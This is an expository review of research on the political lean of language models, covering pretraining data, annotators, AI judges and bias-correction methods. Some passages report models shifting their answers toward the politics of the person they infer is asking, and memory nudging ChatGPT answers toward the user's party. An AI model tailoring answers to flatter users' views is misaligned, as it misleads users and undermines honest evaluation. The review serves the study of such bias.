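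Ceron and colleagues also compared the positions in the training data with the models' own positions on eight policy issues, such as migration and welfare, and found an average correlation of 0.88. For Olmo 3, the correlation was already 0.92 between the base model and its main pretraining data, and it rose only to 0.96 after training on example answers. This fits the view that pretraining sets the political direction, but the positions in different pretraining datasets also correlated at 0.96 on average, so a model would probably match almost any of them, including text it had never seen.

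The higher ratio in the preference data is also hard to interpret, because a count of left-leaning texts doesn't show how often annotators or an AI judge chose a left-leaning response over a right-leaning one. When both responses in a pair lean left, the choice may reflect brevity or accuracy and have little to do with politics.

Lerner and Yvon (2026), in *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, found further evidence that pretraining is a source of political lean. They measured models' perplexity on European party programmes and parliamentary speeches. Perplexity is low when a model predicts a text well. Across ten models, texts from social democratic parties were easier to predict than texts from nationalist parties. Base models and their finished versions had almost identical patterns, with a correlation of 0.99 on European Parliament speeches.

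Later training seems to have changed these patterns very little. However, perplexity measures how familiar a text is to a model, so low perplexity doesn't show that the model favours the argument. In Portugal, speeches from both the radical left and the far right were hard to predict, so the pattern wasn't simply left against right.

### Later training and the developer's choices

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, had models choose which country had acted more justifiably in international conflicts, such as one country shooting down another's aircraft, and varied the countries' names. They tested seven base models and their finished versions. Six of the base models were nearly neutral between countries, but after further training, six of the seven families shifted in the direction associated with the developer's region. Chinese-made models usually moved towards China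 and Western ones away from it.

The largest shift was in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Its base version showed no clear lean, and its finished version favoured China at odds of about 18 to 1. Six of only seven families shifted in the expected direction, which could easily happen by chance (p = 0.125), although a test that also used the size of the shifts gave p = 0.03. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that the base models may have had preferences that the multiple-choice test didn't detect.

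Despite the paper's title, its design can't isolate the effect of human annotators. The finished models differ from the base models in their example answers, preference data, written rules and training methods, and a developer's national setting could affect any of these. The result shows that later training can create a lean in a model's choices even when the base model shows none.

Example answers may shape a model's values more than preference pairs do. *Value Drifts* (2025) tracked Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models through training and found that learning to imitate example answers generally set their values, which later preference training rarely changed. In Olmo 3, the example answers also had the most lopsided political content. Annotators can still influence a model's values at this stage, because some developers pay them to write the examples, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. An audit that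 checks only for bias in annotators' choices would miss this influence.

Developers' written guidelines could plausibly explain a Democratic lean in preference labels, but there is little direct evidence that they do. Neuman and colleagues argue that annotators, who may live outside the West, usually follow guidelines from Western organisations that reward inclusive language and penalise harm. If so, annotators with no attachment to either American party could produce labels that look Democratic. This account is based partly on chatbots' explanations of their own answers, which can't confirm it because chatbots have no record of which stage of training produced an answer. A direct test would give the same annotators two different sets of guidelines and train a model on each resulting set of labels.

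The effects of AI feedback are similarly difficult to separate from those of human feedback. One of Elle's seven reward models, Starling, came from a project that used AI feedback in place of human feedback. Average agreement between the reward models' rankings of political parties was high with Starling included, which hints that the source of the labels made little difference. But the AI that supplies the feedback has usually learned from human preferences, so annotators' politics could reach a new model even if no person labelled its data.

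The best causal evidence on annotators' influence still comes from the experiments that trained models on different groups' feedback. They show that annotators' preferences can change a model, but not how much of an existing product's political lean came from its annotators.

### Reversing an asymmetry with different text

In *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 5,376 debates from the website Debate.org as conversations with Llama and Qwen models and recorded how often a model accepted or reinforced a debater's argument. By the fifth turn, the models did so for 39.0% of left-wing debaters, 15.5% of right-wing ones and 3.3% of those on the radical right. After adjustment for characteristics such as the debater's apparent expertise, left-wing debaters had a 7.6-percentage-point advantage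 over right-wing ones.

When both debaters took part in the same conversation, the models still favoured the left, preferring the left-wing debater in 61% of eligible comparisons and the right-wing debater in 33%. The models agreed only weakly with the people who had voted on the original debates, choosing the same winner 57% of the time.

Left-wing and right-wing debaters usually defend different positions, so the models might have favored left-wing debaters only because they agreed with their conclusions. To test this, the researchers made simulated users with different ideologies defend the same position. A left-wing user might oppose a tax rise because it would burden workers, and a right-wing user because it would expand the state. The models were still 13.6 percentage points more likely to accept the left-wing user's argument. This resembles the partisan penalty among human participants,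 who gave lower ratings to the other party's reasons even when they agreed with its position.

The left-wing arguments may also have been better, even though human annotators had checked that their quality was comparable. The last experiment avoids this problem by training copies of each model on political articles from either Wikipedia or Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia from Elon Musk's company xAI whose content is to the right of Wikipedia's. The two collections covered the same 52,304 subjects, and the simulated users' profiles stayed the same.

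| Model | Left-wing advantage after Wikipedia | Left-wing advantage after Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 13.1 points | −1.2 points |
| Qwen3-32B | 8.6 points | 0.1 points |

Training on different text therefore removed the asymmetry in the larger model and slightly reversed it in the smaller one, without any new preference labels. A difference in the quality of the users' arguments can't explain the change, because the test was the same for both copies. But the experiment doesn't establish that pretraining text caused the original asymmetry, because training on conservative annotators' preferences might also have removed it.

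### What is public about annotators

To trace a political lean to annotators, an auditor would need to know who labelled the political prompts, what instructions they followed and how often an AI judge replaced them. None of the audits above reports the annotators' party affiliations. Elle used PRISM because it describes its participants in unusual detail, but politics was not among the nine traits it supplied for the analysis, which included religion, education and marital status.

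Tam's summary of Meta's account of Llama 3.1 lists the training stages in order but doesn't show whose preferences Meta used. Tam also notes that newer reasoning models learn partly from tasks with checkable results, such as whether a program passes its tests. This reduces the need for human ratings in mathematics and coding. Political arguments have no such check, so a crowd of annotators, a small team of experts or an AI judge with written principles still has to rate them.

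Lambert reports that leading companies still value human preference data, but this doesn't show how much of that data concerns politics or whether it comes from ordinary annotators or specialists. It is therefore uncertain how much today's leading chatbots depend on crowd preferences for political topics.

### From a model's answers to a cause

An audit of answers can show that a model leans politically, on which topics and under which conditions, and the conditions matter a great deal. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All six leaned left when the prompt did not describe the person asking, but the answers moved right when it presented that person as a conservative Republican. Rightward shifts were about eight times as large as leftward ones.

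According to the paper, models adapt to the kind of person they expect to be asking, and their usual left lean is partly an adaptation to a presumed left-leaning researcher. A simpler possible explanation for some of the asymmetry is that a model whose answers are already close to Democrats' has little room to move further left. Either way, a single score from a standard questionnaire is a poor measure of how a chatbot treats all its users.

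Finding the same political lean in different companies' models doesn't show what caused it. *The Hidden Bias* (2025) found that all the models it tested leaned left and suggested that they had learned from similarly slanted text. That would produce this pattern, but so would companies hiring from the same pool of annotators, writing similar guidelines or training on one another's models' answers.

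Comparing versions of a model from different stages of training can help auditors narrow down the source of a political lean. If the lean is present before any annotator has contributed, annotators can't be its only source. If it first appears after preference training, preferences are a more likely cause, but the auditor still has to separate the annotators' influence from that of their instructions and the responses they had to choose between.

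The direction of a trained model's political lean can mislead an auditor about its annotators' preferences. Suppose a base model is nine times as likely to argue for stricter gun laws as against them, and its annotators slightly favour the arguments against. Training on their choices might reduce the odds from 9:1 to 3:1. An auditor who saw only the finished model would find a clear left lean and might blame left-leaning annotators, even though the annotators had pushed the model to the right.

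## Human panels and AI judges in political evaluations

Whoever judges whether a model's political answers are good or fair may also be partisan. Some researchers ask members of the public, while others use AI judges, which cost less and can score thousands of answers. The studies below test how people and AI judges score the answers of finished models, but they don't measure the effect of training a model on those scores.

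### What 10,007 Americans thought

In 2025 Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked Americans to judge the political slant of language models' answers. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* reports that 10,007 people made 180,126 assessments of 24 models on 30 political topics, or about 18 per person and 250 for each combination of model and topic. Participants compared pairs of answers without seeing which models had written them, so their opinions of Elon Musk or OpenAI couldn't directly affect their ratings.

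Democrats and Republicans mostly agreed on which way the models' answers leaned. Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, reports that on 18 of the 30 questions, both groups saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans perceived a stronger slant than Democrats did, and saw it in the models of all eight companies, compared with seven for Democrats.

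One left-leaning answer, from a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba, argued for abolishing the death penalty because it gives people no second chance. It did not mention victims' families or the possibility that executions deter crime. A Democrat who opposes the death penalty can still notice these omissions.

Because the parties differed in how far left they placed the answers, it is harder to tell whether a model is neutral than to tell which of two models leans further left. Suppose Democrats give one model an average slant of −0.1 and Republicans give it −0.5, where 0 is neutral and negative numbers are left-leaning. A second model gets +0.1 from Democrats and −0.3 from Republicans. Any mix of the two parties places the first model further left. But the second model scores −0.1 on a balanced panel and +0.02 on a panel that is 80% Democratic, so the panel's makeup determines which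 side of neutral it falls on. In the actual ratings, Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral on average, although Republicans perceived a slant in both.

The ranking of companies also changed within months. In the first results, OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, four times as strong as Google's, followed by those of Musk's xAI. In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall describes a later run with models released by late summer 2025. In that run, xAI's Grok ranked as the most left-leaning, and Democrats saw a left slant in three of the five major models. Companies have since replaced most of these models, so the rankings are weak evidence about current products.

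The researchers also instructed the models to take a neutral stance. Annotators, especially Republicans, then perceived less slant. Harrison reports that annotators also rated the answers higher in quality and were more willing to use the model. A Google model's neutral answer on the death penalty gave strong arguments from both sides and noted that Americans disagree.

The neutral answers also contained more words such as "complex", "careful" and "balance", which could lower the perceived slant without making the substance fairer. An answer might call an issue complex, then give three strong reasons for one side and a weak one for the other. Hall also acknowledges that an answer people perceive as neutral may not be factually correct. Most of the 30 topics are questions of values, so the results don't show how annotators would react to a plain statement of fact that one party disputes.

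### Agreement on slant, disagreement on quality

Raters can agree on an answer's political slant and still disagree on its quality. A Democrat and a Republican can both see that an answer favours abolishing the death penalty, but the Democrat may rate it higher than the Republican does because she finds its reasons convincing.

In Hall's later results, Democrats and Republicans each gave higher quality ratings to answers slanted toward their own party than independents and members of the other party did. Yet all three groups rated answers without a slant much higher than slanted ones. In this setting, the congeniality effect, or the tendency to favor answers that match one's own politics, was smaller than the shared preference for balance.

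Suppose everyone rates a balanced answer 4.0, an answer slanted towards their own side 3.4, and one slanted towards the other side 2.8. If one rating point equals one point of Bradley–Terry score, Democrats prefer the balanced answer to the left-slanted one 65% of the time and Republicans 77% of the time, so the balanced answer wins whatever the panel's makeup. But the panel's majority party determines which of the two slanted answers wins. A panel that is 80% Democratic would choose the left-slanted answer over the right-slanted one 59% of the time, and a panel that is 80% Republican would choose it 41% of the time.

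These results don't necessarily conflict with the experiments in which people's beliefs affected their ratings more than argument quality did, because the tasks differ. Participants in those experiments read arguments, which are supposed to take a side, whereas Hall's annotators read answers to open questions such as whether the United States should keep the death penalty. Someone who asks a chatbot to write a case for stricter gun laws hasn't asked for balance. If two models each write a one-sided argument, annotators have no balanced option to choose, and Democrats and Republicans may well prefer different responses.

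Slant and low quality ratings may also be linked because annotators are quicker to call an answer slanted when they already think it is poor. The neutrality instruction provides better evidence, because the researchers changed how the models answered instead of sorting existing answers by their ratings. But the instruction changed tone and content together, so we can't tell which change people liked.

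### The companies' own tests

Surveys of this size are too expensive to repeat for every new model, and companies have turned to AI judges. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 prompts on 100 topics. Each topic has five questions, which range from charged liberal wording through neutral wording to charged conservative wording. GPT-5 thinking, one of OpenAI's own models, scores each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. Its instructions tell it to penalise five faults:

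- dismissing the user's political view
- amplifying the user's slant
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one of several legitimate perspectives
- refusing to answer without a valid reason

Among OpenAI's older models, o3 and GPT-4o had the worst bias scores, at 0.138 and 0.107. The company reports that its GPT-5 models reduced bias by about 30%. Even the reference answers OpenAI created to illustrate objectivity did not score 0.

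Charged liberal prompts made the models less objective than charged conservative prompts did. The models may tend to go along with liberal users more, but the liberal prompts may also have been more provocative.

OpenAI also applied the test to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that less than 0.01% of all responses showed signs of political bias. Most of the responses in the sample had nothing to do with politics. If one response in a hundred were political, up to 1% of political answers could be biased.

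Democrats and Republicans could apply this test's rule about legitimate perspectives differently. They may agree that an answer omits a view but disagree about whether the view should be included. GPT-5 thinking decides such cases using a standard that OpenAI wrote.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a different design, called paired prompts. A model gets two requests on the same topic from opposing political perspectives, and an AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, compares the responses. The test has 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, including requests for persuasive essays, stories, jokes and analysis. The main score, even-handedness, depends on whether the model engages with both requests in similar depth and with similarly strong evidence. A model that wrote three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly.

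| Model | Even-handedness | System prompt during the test |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | None |
| Grok 4 | 96% | Its own |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | Its own |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | Its own |
| GPT-5 | 89% | None |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | Its own |

Claude had a system prompt, a set of instructions given to a model before a conversation starts, that included directions to be even-handed. GPT-5 and Gemini had no system prompt, so the comparison reflects differences in prompting as well as between models. Anthropic treats the differences among the top four models as too small to matter.

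The judge also recorded how often responses acknowledged opposing views. Llama 4 did so 31% of the time and Grok 4 did so 34% of the time, although the two were 30 points apart on even-handedness. A model can mention the other side often and still write much better essays for one side.

Anthropic has continued to use the test. *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) gives scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for two newer models, again using a Claude model as the judge, reports 98.3% for Claude Mythos 5.1 without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. The score rose because Mythos 5.1 responded more fairly to requests for humorous stories that argue a political position and requests to persuade the user.

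A judge that compares two responses from the same model doesn't have to decide where the political centre lies. But it must still decide whether a left-wing essay and a right-wing essay are equally good, and a congeniality effect could distort that decision. If a judge adds half a point to every left-wing essay, a pair will look equal only when the right-wing essay is half a point better. Training a model to do well on this test would then produce one that argues better for the right than for the left, even though the judge leans left. The even-handedness score alone doesn't show which side got the weaker response.

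### AI judges compared with people

In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall argues that companies shouldn't use their own models to grade themselves, both because the public may not trust the results and because AI judges' ratings of slant often differed from those of ordinary Americans in his team's research. He told Harrison in 2025 that AI could not yet predict users' perceptions accurately.

More recently, *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) found moderate agreement between people and AI judges on the slant of model responses. Three people rated 100 responses from −3 (extreme left) to +3 (extreme right). Their average ratings had a correlation of 0.626 with the average ratings of three AI judges, so one set of averages accounts for about 39% of the variation in the other. The study deliberately used the kind of response on which the AI judges agreed least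 with one another, so agreement with people might be higher on easier cases.

The three people were volunteers from the researchers' own lab, too few to represent Democrats and Republicans separately. A correlation ignores constant differences, so it also can't show whether the AI judges and the people agree on where the centre is.

Models seem to misjudge where the political centre is on some tasks. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) found that models often classified neutral news articles as left-leaning, and that they correctly identified 19.2% of far-left content but only 2.0% of far-right content. An AI judge with the same tendencies would report a left slant in a neutral chatbot and might miss the most extreme right-wing answers. However, news articles differ from chatbot answers, and the low accuracy on both extremes suggests that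 the models may simply have rarely used the extreme labels.

### Taking sides where people disagree

A model that gives balanced answers to users may still favour one side when it judges other answers. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) tested this with ten sets of questions on which people disagree, including political controversies, moral dilemmas and matters of taste. Each question had two possible positions.

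Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, first answered the questions themselves and could call a question debatable. Each model then judged two short responses, one for each position, written by another copy of the same model. In one version, the judge saw both responses together and could declare a tie. In the other, it scored each response separately from 0 to 10, and equal scores counted as neutral. The researchers varied the order of the two positions and limited responses to 100 words, because AI judges can favour a response for its place or length.

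On controversial questions, the share of neutral results fell by 79 to 96 percentage points when the models judged responses by comparing two at a time, and by 46 to 68 points when they scored each response separately. A developer therefore can't assume that a model that gives users balanced answers will also be a neutral judge.

A judge may rightly prefer one of two 100-word arguments for its quality rather than its politics. Radharapu and colleagues found that the judges considered reasoning and presentation. When the responses were a single word, such as "yes" or "no", the judges gave both very low scores. A judge that scored only the conclusion would have rated one of those words higher.

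Other results suggest that the judges themselves affected the verdicts. In a debate version of the task, two copies of a model argued opposite positions and a third model chose the winner or declared a tie. The share of ties depended far more on the judge than on the debaters. Claude 3.5 Haiku declared ties in 8% to 11% of debates and Llama 3.1 8B in 62% to 65%, whichever model was debating. A low rate of ties doesn't by itself show that a judge favors the left or the right.

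The judges' reasons didn't always follow party lines either. They relied on constitutional precedent when the topic was birthright citizenship for the children of undocumented immigrants or removing "In God We Trust" from the currency. Precedent supports birthright citizenship, which Democrats tend to favour, and keeping the motto, which Republicans tend to favour. A judge that habitually relied on precedent would favour the status quo more than it would favour either party.

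If a developer used such a judge to label training data, the model could learn a strong preference where people are evenly divided. The Bradley–Terry formula gives two arguments equal rewards when a panel splits evenly between them, but if an AI judge picks the same one 95% of the time, that argument's reward is about 2.9 points higher. Radharapu and colleagues tested models from 2024, and newer judges may declare more ties. The same calculation still applies to any judge that chooses more consistently than the people it replaces.

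### Consistency is not neutrality

Anthropic tested its AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, by repeating part of the evaluation with other models. Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 92% of the time and with Claude Opus 4.1 94% of the time on whether a pair of responses was even-handed. In a similar evaluation with human annotators, agreement was 85%. Anthropic concludes that the models were substantially more consistent than people.

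Much of this agreement could arise by chance, because most pairs pass. The six models' scores average about 90%, and two judges who each pass 90% of pairs at random will agree 82% of the time. After correcting for chance, 92% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.56, and 94% to about 0.67. The human kappa would be about 0.17 if people passed pairs at the same rate, but the human evaluation may have used different pairs.

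Claude and GPT-5 also interpreted the instructions differently. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, their grades differed most for Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one response sounded neutral but didn't do what the user had asked, or in which one side got a clearer and more persuasive case. Claude failed such pairs. Most people would probably agree with Claude in the first situation, but the second requires judging how good the arguments are, and Democrats and Republicans may differ on that.

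Even perfect agreement would leave open whether both judges were wrong in the same way. We can think of a judge's slant score as the sum of three parts:

score = reference slant + error shared by all judges + this judge's own error

An answer's political slant has no objectively correct value, so evaluators have to choose a reference, such as the midpoint between the average ratings of Democrats and Republicans. Suppose three answers have reference slants of −1 (left-leaning), 0 (neutral) and +1 (right-leaning), and two AI judges both score them −2, −1 and 0. The judges agree exactly with each other and their scores correlate perfectly with the reference, but both rate the neutral answer as left-leaning and the right-leaning answer as neutral.

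Comparing judges with one another reveals only the errors they don't share. Adding more judges doesn't remove an error they share, just as adding annotators doesn't remove a shared misconception about the other party. AI judges may share errors for the same reasons that different companies' models share a political lean, such as similar training text. The judges in Anthropic's comparison also used the same written instructions, so any bias in those instructions would affect them all.

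Disagreement among human raters can be more informative than an AI judge's consistency because it can show whether ratings differ by party. Careless annotators could produce the 85% human agreement that Anthropic reports, but so could a large panel, evenly divided between two parties, whose members agree 95% of the time within each party and 75% across parties. Reporting agreement within and across parties separately would distinguish the two cases, but these figures can't be calculated if an AI judge replaces the panel.

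A better test of neutrality would compare the AI judge's scores with those of Democrats and Republicans separately. If its scores are much closer to one party's average than to the other's, it is in effect rating like a member of that party. Researchers could also give it pairs of texts that argue for opposite conclusions with the same structure and equally strong evidence, and check whether it scores them equally.

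### Two judges in the Princeton audit

An audit of ChatGPT by Princeton University researchers shows how a study can draw a useful conclusion from AI judges without assuming they are neutral. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes how the researchers recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races, in the last days before the November 2026 midterm elections. The users' own accounts sent ChatGPT questions about candidates, the administration, local election news and how to vote.

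Each question was put to ChatGPT four times from each account, twice with its memory of earlier conversations on and twice with it off. Two AI judges, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1, then rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side). The judges received the four answers together in random order, without labels showing which had used memory.

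To separate the effect of memory from ordinary variation in ChatGPT's answers, the researchers measured the average difference in slant between answers with and without memory, then subtracted the average difference between two answers with the same memory setting. The remainder was 0.12 standard deviations, or about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. Memory also moved answers towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations, or roughly 0.08 points. These results are preliminary, and a shift that small would be impossible to notice in a single answer.

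The audit compares answers to the same question, so a constant error in the judges cancels out. Suppose ChatGPT's answers to a Democrat have a slant of −0.4 without memory and −0.5 with it. If both judges place everything one point too far left, they will score the answers −1.4 and −1.5, and the difference is still −0.1. The judges can detect a shift towards the user's party even if they misplace the centre. They can't establish whether ChatGPT's answers are neutral on average, because the shared error would remain in the average.

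Subtraction doesn't remove every error. If the judges were less sensitive to right-wing slant, as the models in Sakhawat and colleagues' study seem to have been, they might score a shift to the right at only half its size, so equal shifts of 0.2 points for Democrats and Republicans would appear as 0.2 and 0.1. The judges might also guess which answers used memory if these mentioned the user's job or interests. Showing them four answers at once could make small differences seem larger than they would to a user who reads only one.

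The judges found an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to questions about how to vote. One of the two was given to a Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy. The answer she received without memory scored 0 for slant, while the one with memory scored −3 and recommended the Democratic candidate. Most of the measured slant was subtler and seemed to come from what the answers emphasised.

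In another example, a Republican in Ohio asked which Senate candidate to support if prescription drug costs mattered most. The judges scored the answer −1.5 without memory and a more neutral 0 with it. But the answer without memory may have served the user better if the Democratic candidate's plans would do more to lower drug prices. Democratic and Republican annotators could agree that this answer favoured the Democrat and still disagree about whether that was a fault.

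## Tests of ways to reduce, correct or preserve the divergence

A developer who finds that Democrats and Republicans rate arguments differently can change the annotators' task, correct their labels afterwards, or stop combining the labels into a single verdict. Researchers have tested all three approaches, mostly by measuring how people label text. A few also trained a language model, and almost none of the tests used ratings of political arguments.

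### Asking annotators what other people would say

In belief elicitation, annotators judge a text and then estimate how other people will judge it. It resembles vicarious annotation, except that annotators can estimate the average of a mixed panel instead of one group's view. Jakobsen, Bjerre-Nielsen and Böhm tested it on 641 Democrats and 619 Republicans in *Reducing annotator bias by belief elicitation* (2024).

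Participants used a slider from 0 to 1 to show how much they agreed that a statement was an argument. They then gave a range they expected to contain the average answer of about 1,000 people, half from each party. The researchers chose statements that had divided the parties in a pilot study, such as one claiming that more guns mean less crime, so the partisan gaps are probably larger than they would be for typical text.

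| Statements and question | Democrats' median | Republicans' median | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic side, own judgement | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.15 |
| Democratic side, expected average | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.02 |
| Republican side, own judgement | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.14 |
| Republican side, expected average | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.01 |

Paying people for accurate estimates made no noteworthy difference. In a second experiment, 169 Democrats and 161 Republicans estimated each party's average separately, and the researchers took the midpoint of the two estimates. The gaps fell from 0.05 and 0.10 to 0.01. Participants gave clearly different estimates for the two parties, so they weren't just choosing the middle of the scale.

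The parties' estimates agreed with each other but were partly wrong. In the first experiment, the true average for the Democratic statements was about 0.67, while participants' estimates averaged about 0.58. The second experiment suggests that the estimates were low because people exaggerated how strongly Republicans would reject those statements. The estimates also understated a real difference between the texts. Participants' own ratings averaged 0.17 higher for the Democratic statements than for the Republican ones, and even Republicans rated the Democratic statements higher, but the estimated gap was only 0.08.

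Estimates are still more accurate for small panels, because they vary much less from person to person than people's own judgements do. When the researchers drew random samples from their data, estimates came closer to the true average with fewer than 19 annotators per statement. If all the annotators came from one party, estimates were better up to about 40. Most datasets have between one and five annotators per item, so the method could help many of them. On larger panels, the shared misconception about Republicans adds more error than the random variation in people's own judgements.

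Jakobsen and colleagues asked whether a statement was an argument, not how good it was, and did not train a model on the answers. The method might also reduce the congeniality effect in quality ratings, but that remains untested.

### Looking for evidence before rating

Partisans who disagree about the facts may disagree less after checking them. In *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments*, Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues (2021) asked American crowdworkers to rate how misleading 368 news articles were, from 1 to 7. Some only read the article. Others first searched for evidence and submitted the best link they found. The rest reviewed up to four of those links, including the ones most popular among liberals, moderates and conservatives. For each method, 18 liberals and 18 conservatives rated each article, and the researchers correlated the two groups'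 average ratings.

| Articles | No research | Own search | Links supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| First collection, political | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| First collection, other topics | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Second collection | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

The improvement was largest on the political articles in the first collection. In the second, which included popular articles from liberal and conservative outlets, research made almost no difference. Some partisan divergence remained after people searched for evidence. The correlation between liberals and conservatives was 0.88, compared with an expected 0.94 between two random groups of 18.

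The search group may have ended up with more careful people, because only 28% of those assigned to search passed the qualification stage, compared with 41% of those assigned just to read. That can't easily explain why people who received links had the highest correlation overall, because 39% of them passed.

However, a higher correlation doesn't prove that liberals' and conservatives' ratings moved closer together. People who saw evidence agreed more often that an article was either not misleading at all or extremely misleading. This spreads the articles' average ratings further apart, which raises the correlation even if the gap between the two groups stays the same.

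Research could help annotators judge a factual premise in a political argument, such as the claim that waiting periods reduce suicides, but it could not settle whether fewer suicides justify a burden on lawful gun owners. We should therefore expect it to help more with disagreements about facts than with disagreements about values.

### Adjusting the labels afterwards

If a developer has already collected the labels, the simplest correction is to reweight them. On a panel that is 65% Democratic and 35% Republican, counting every Republican label 1.86 times gives the parties equal weight. *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (2025) similarly copies labels from under-represented annotators until the data match the population. This improved the calibration of models that detect offensive language. The benefit for hate speech, which was rare in the data, was harder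 to assess.

Weighting changes how much each party's ratings count, but it doesn't change the congeniality effect within each party. It also can't add information. If only three Republicans judged an argument, copying their labels makes their individual quirks count for more.

Bias-adjusted DPO, the method that Ferrara and colleagues tested on signatures and answer length, instead tries to estimate the bias itself. The developer first declares an attribute that should not earn a reward, such as arguing for stricter gun laws. The method then gives each annotator, k, a number, θ_k, for how much that person favours the attribute, and adds it to the Bradley–Terry formula:

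P(k prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B + θ_k(d_A − d_B))))

Here d is 1 for a response with the attribute and 0 for one without it. If both arguments support stricter laws, or neither does, the extra term is zero and training works as in ordinary DPO.

Suppose a Democrat's θ is 1.2 and the two arguments start with equal rewards. If she chooses the argument for stricter laws, her bias explains part of the choice, so the pair's weight in training is 0.23 instead of the 0.50 it would have under ordinary DPO. If she chooses the argument against stricter laws, the weight rises to 0.77 because she chose it despite her bias.

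In the signature experiments, this method removed 81% to 95% of the shift that ordinary DPO had caused. With real annotators who favoured long answers, it removed about half of the added length. An AI judge that saw the answers without the signatures rated the signature models no worse on quality.

In the smaller model, the correction removed 89% of the shift for a preference that all the simulated annotators tended to share, but 81% for one that divided them. Opposing votes partly cancel in the totals, which makes the average bias look smaller than it is, and the same would happen with Democrats' and Republicans' votes.

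### Someone has to declare what counts as bias

Bias-adjusted DPO still can't identify how much of a shared preference is bias, because the model predicts the same choices if every annotator's bias is raised and the attribute's reward is lowered by the same amount. In the earlier panel, Democrats favour the left argument by 1.6 points and Republicans favour the right one by 0.8. The left argument might be better by 0.4 points, or the two might be equally good.

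The trained model depends on which account the developer adopts. With β = 0.1, treating a lead of 0.4 as true would multiply the odds of the left argument by about 55, while the other account would leave them unchanged. By default, the method keeps the attribute about as common as it was in the starting model, which would preserve any political lean that model already had. The developer can instead set a target, such as equal numbers of left-wing and right-wing arguments, but this would ignore any real difference in quality between the two sides.

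Ferrara and colleagues acknowledge that this choice is normative and recommend involving the people it affects. They note that the method corrects only attributes that the developer declares and software can identify in a response. The side an argument takes is harder to identify than its length, particularly when the argument concedes points to the other side. Nobody has yet tested the method on political arguments.

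### Predicting each annotator separately

Ali and colleagues trained on every individual rating, but this still produces a single model of everyone's preferences. Another approach is to predict how particular people would judge a text and let the developer choose whose judgements count.

Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, built such a system for toxic comments. The developer specifies a jury of 12, for example six liberals and six conservatives. The system fills the seats with annotators from the dataset who fit the description, predicts how each would rate a new comment, and repeats this with other juries of the same composition.

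The data came from 17,280 annotators who reported their political affiliation, race, gender and other characteristics. The system's predictions of individual ratings were off by an average of 0.61 points on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 0.90 for a standard model that predicted the same rating for everyone and 0.81 for a version that used only people's group memberships. Group membership therefore accounted for less than a third of the improvement. A person's past ratings were much more informative, so a developer who models annotators only as Democrats or Republicans will miss most of what distinguishes them.

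In a test of a system that lets users choose a jury, 18 content moderators chose juries whose verdicts differed from a standard model's on 14% of comments. The system can also find the smallest change in a jury that would reverse its verdict. For an argument about guns, this would show whether replacing one Democrat with a Republican was enough, but not which jury was right.

Few researchers have tried to model how individual annotators judge argument quality. Romberg and colleagues found one project that predicted how subjective a label was and another that compared ways of modelling individual annotators. The second used a dataset with five annotators and no information about their backgrounds, so it could not test for partisan differences.

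### Simulating a panel

A language model can also simulate annotators. *A Multi-persona Framework for Argument Quality Assessment* (Jin, Bao and colleagues, 2025) used a model to generate several personas suited to each argument, reason as each one, and produce a quality score. The method consistently outperformed strong alternatives on two IBM datasets, including the collection of about 30,000 arguments by Gretz and colleagues.

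The target in both datasets was a score that combined many people's judgements, so a simulated panel could predict it well and still be wrong about how Democrats and Republicans differ. Elle found that reward models usually matched a group less well when told to judge as its members, which is a reason to check simulated partisans against real ones.

*Modular Pluralism* (2024) describes a system that gives the simulated groups different knowledge as well as different instructions. Its researchers trained six small models on left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news or social media. A larger model could then summarise their comments, pick the one that best fitted a particular group, or combine the answers according to each group's share of the population. When asked for the most common survey answer among a party's supporters, the system was right 54% of the time with both Llama 2 and ChatGPT,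 compared with 47% and 49% respectively for the best alternative.

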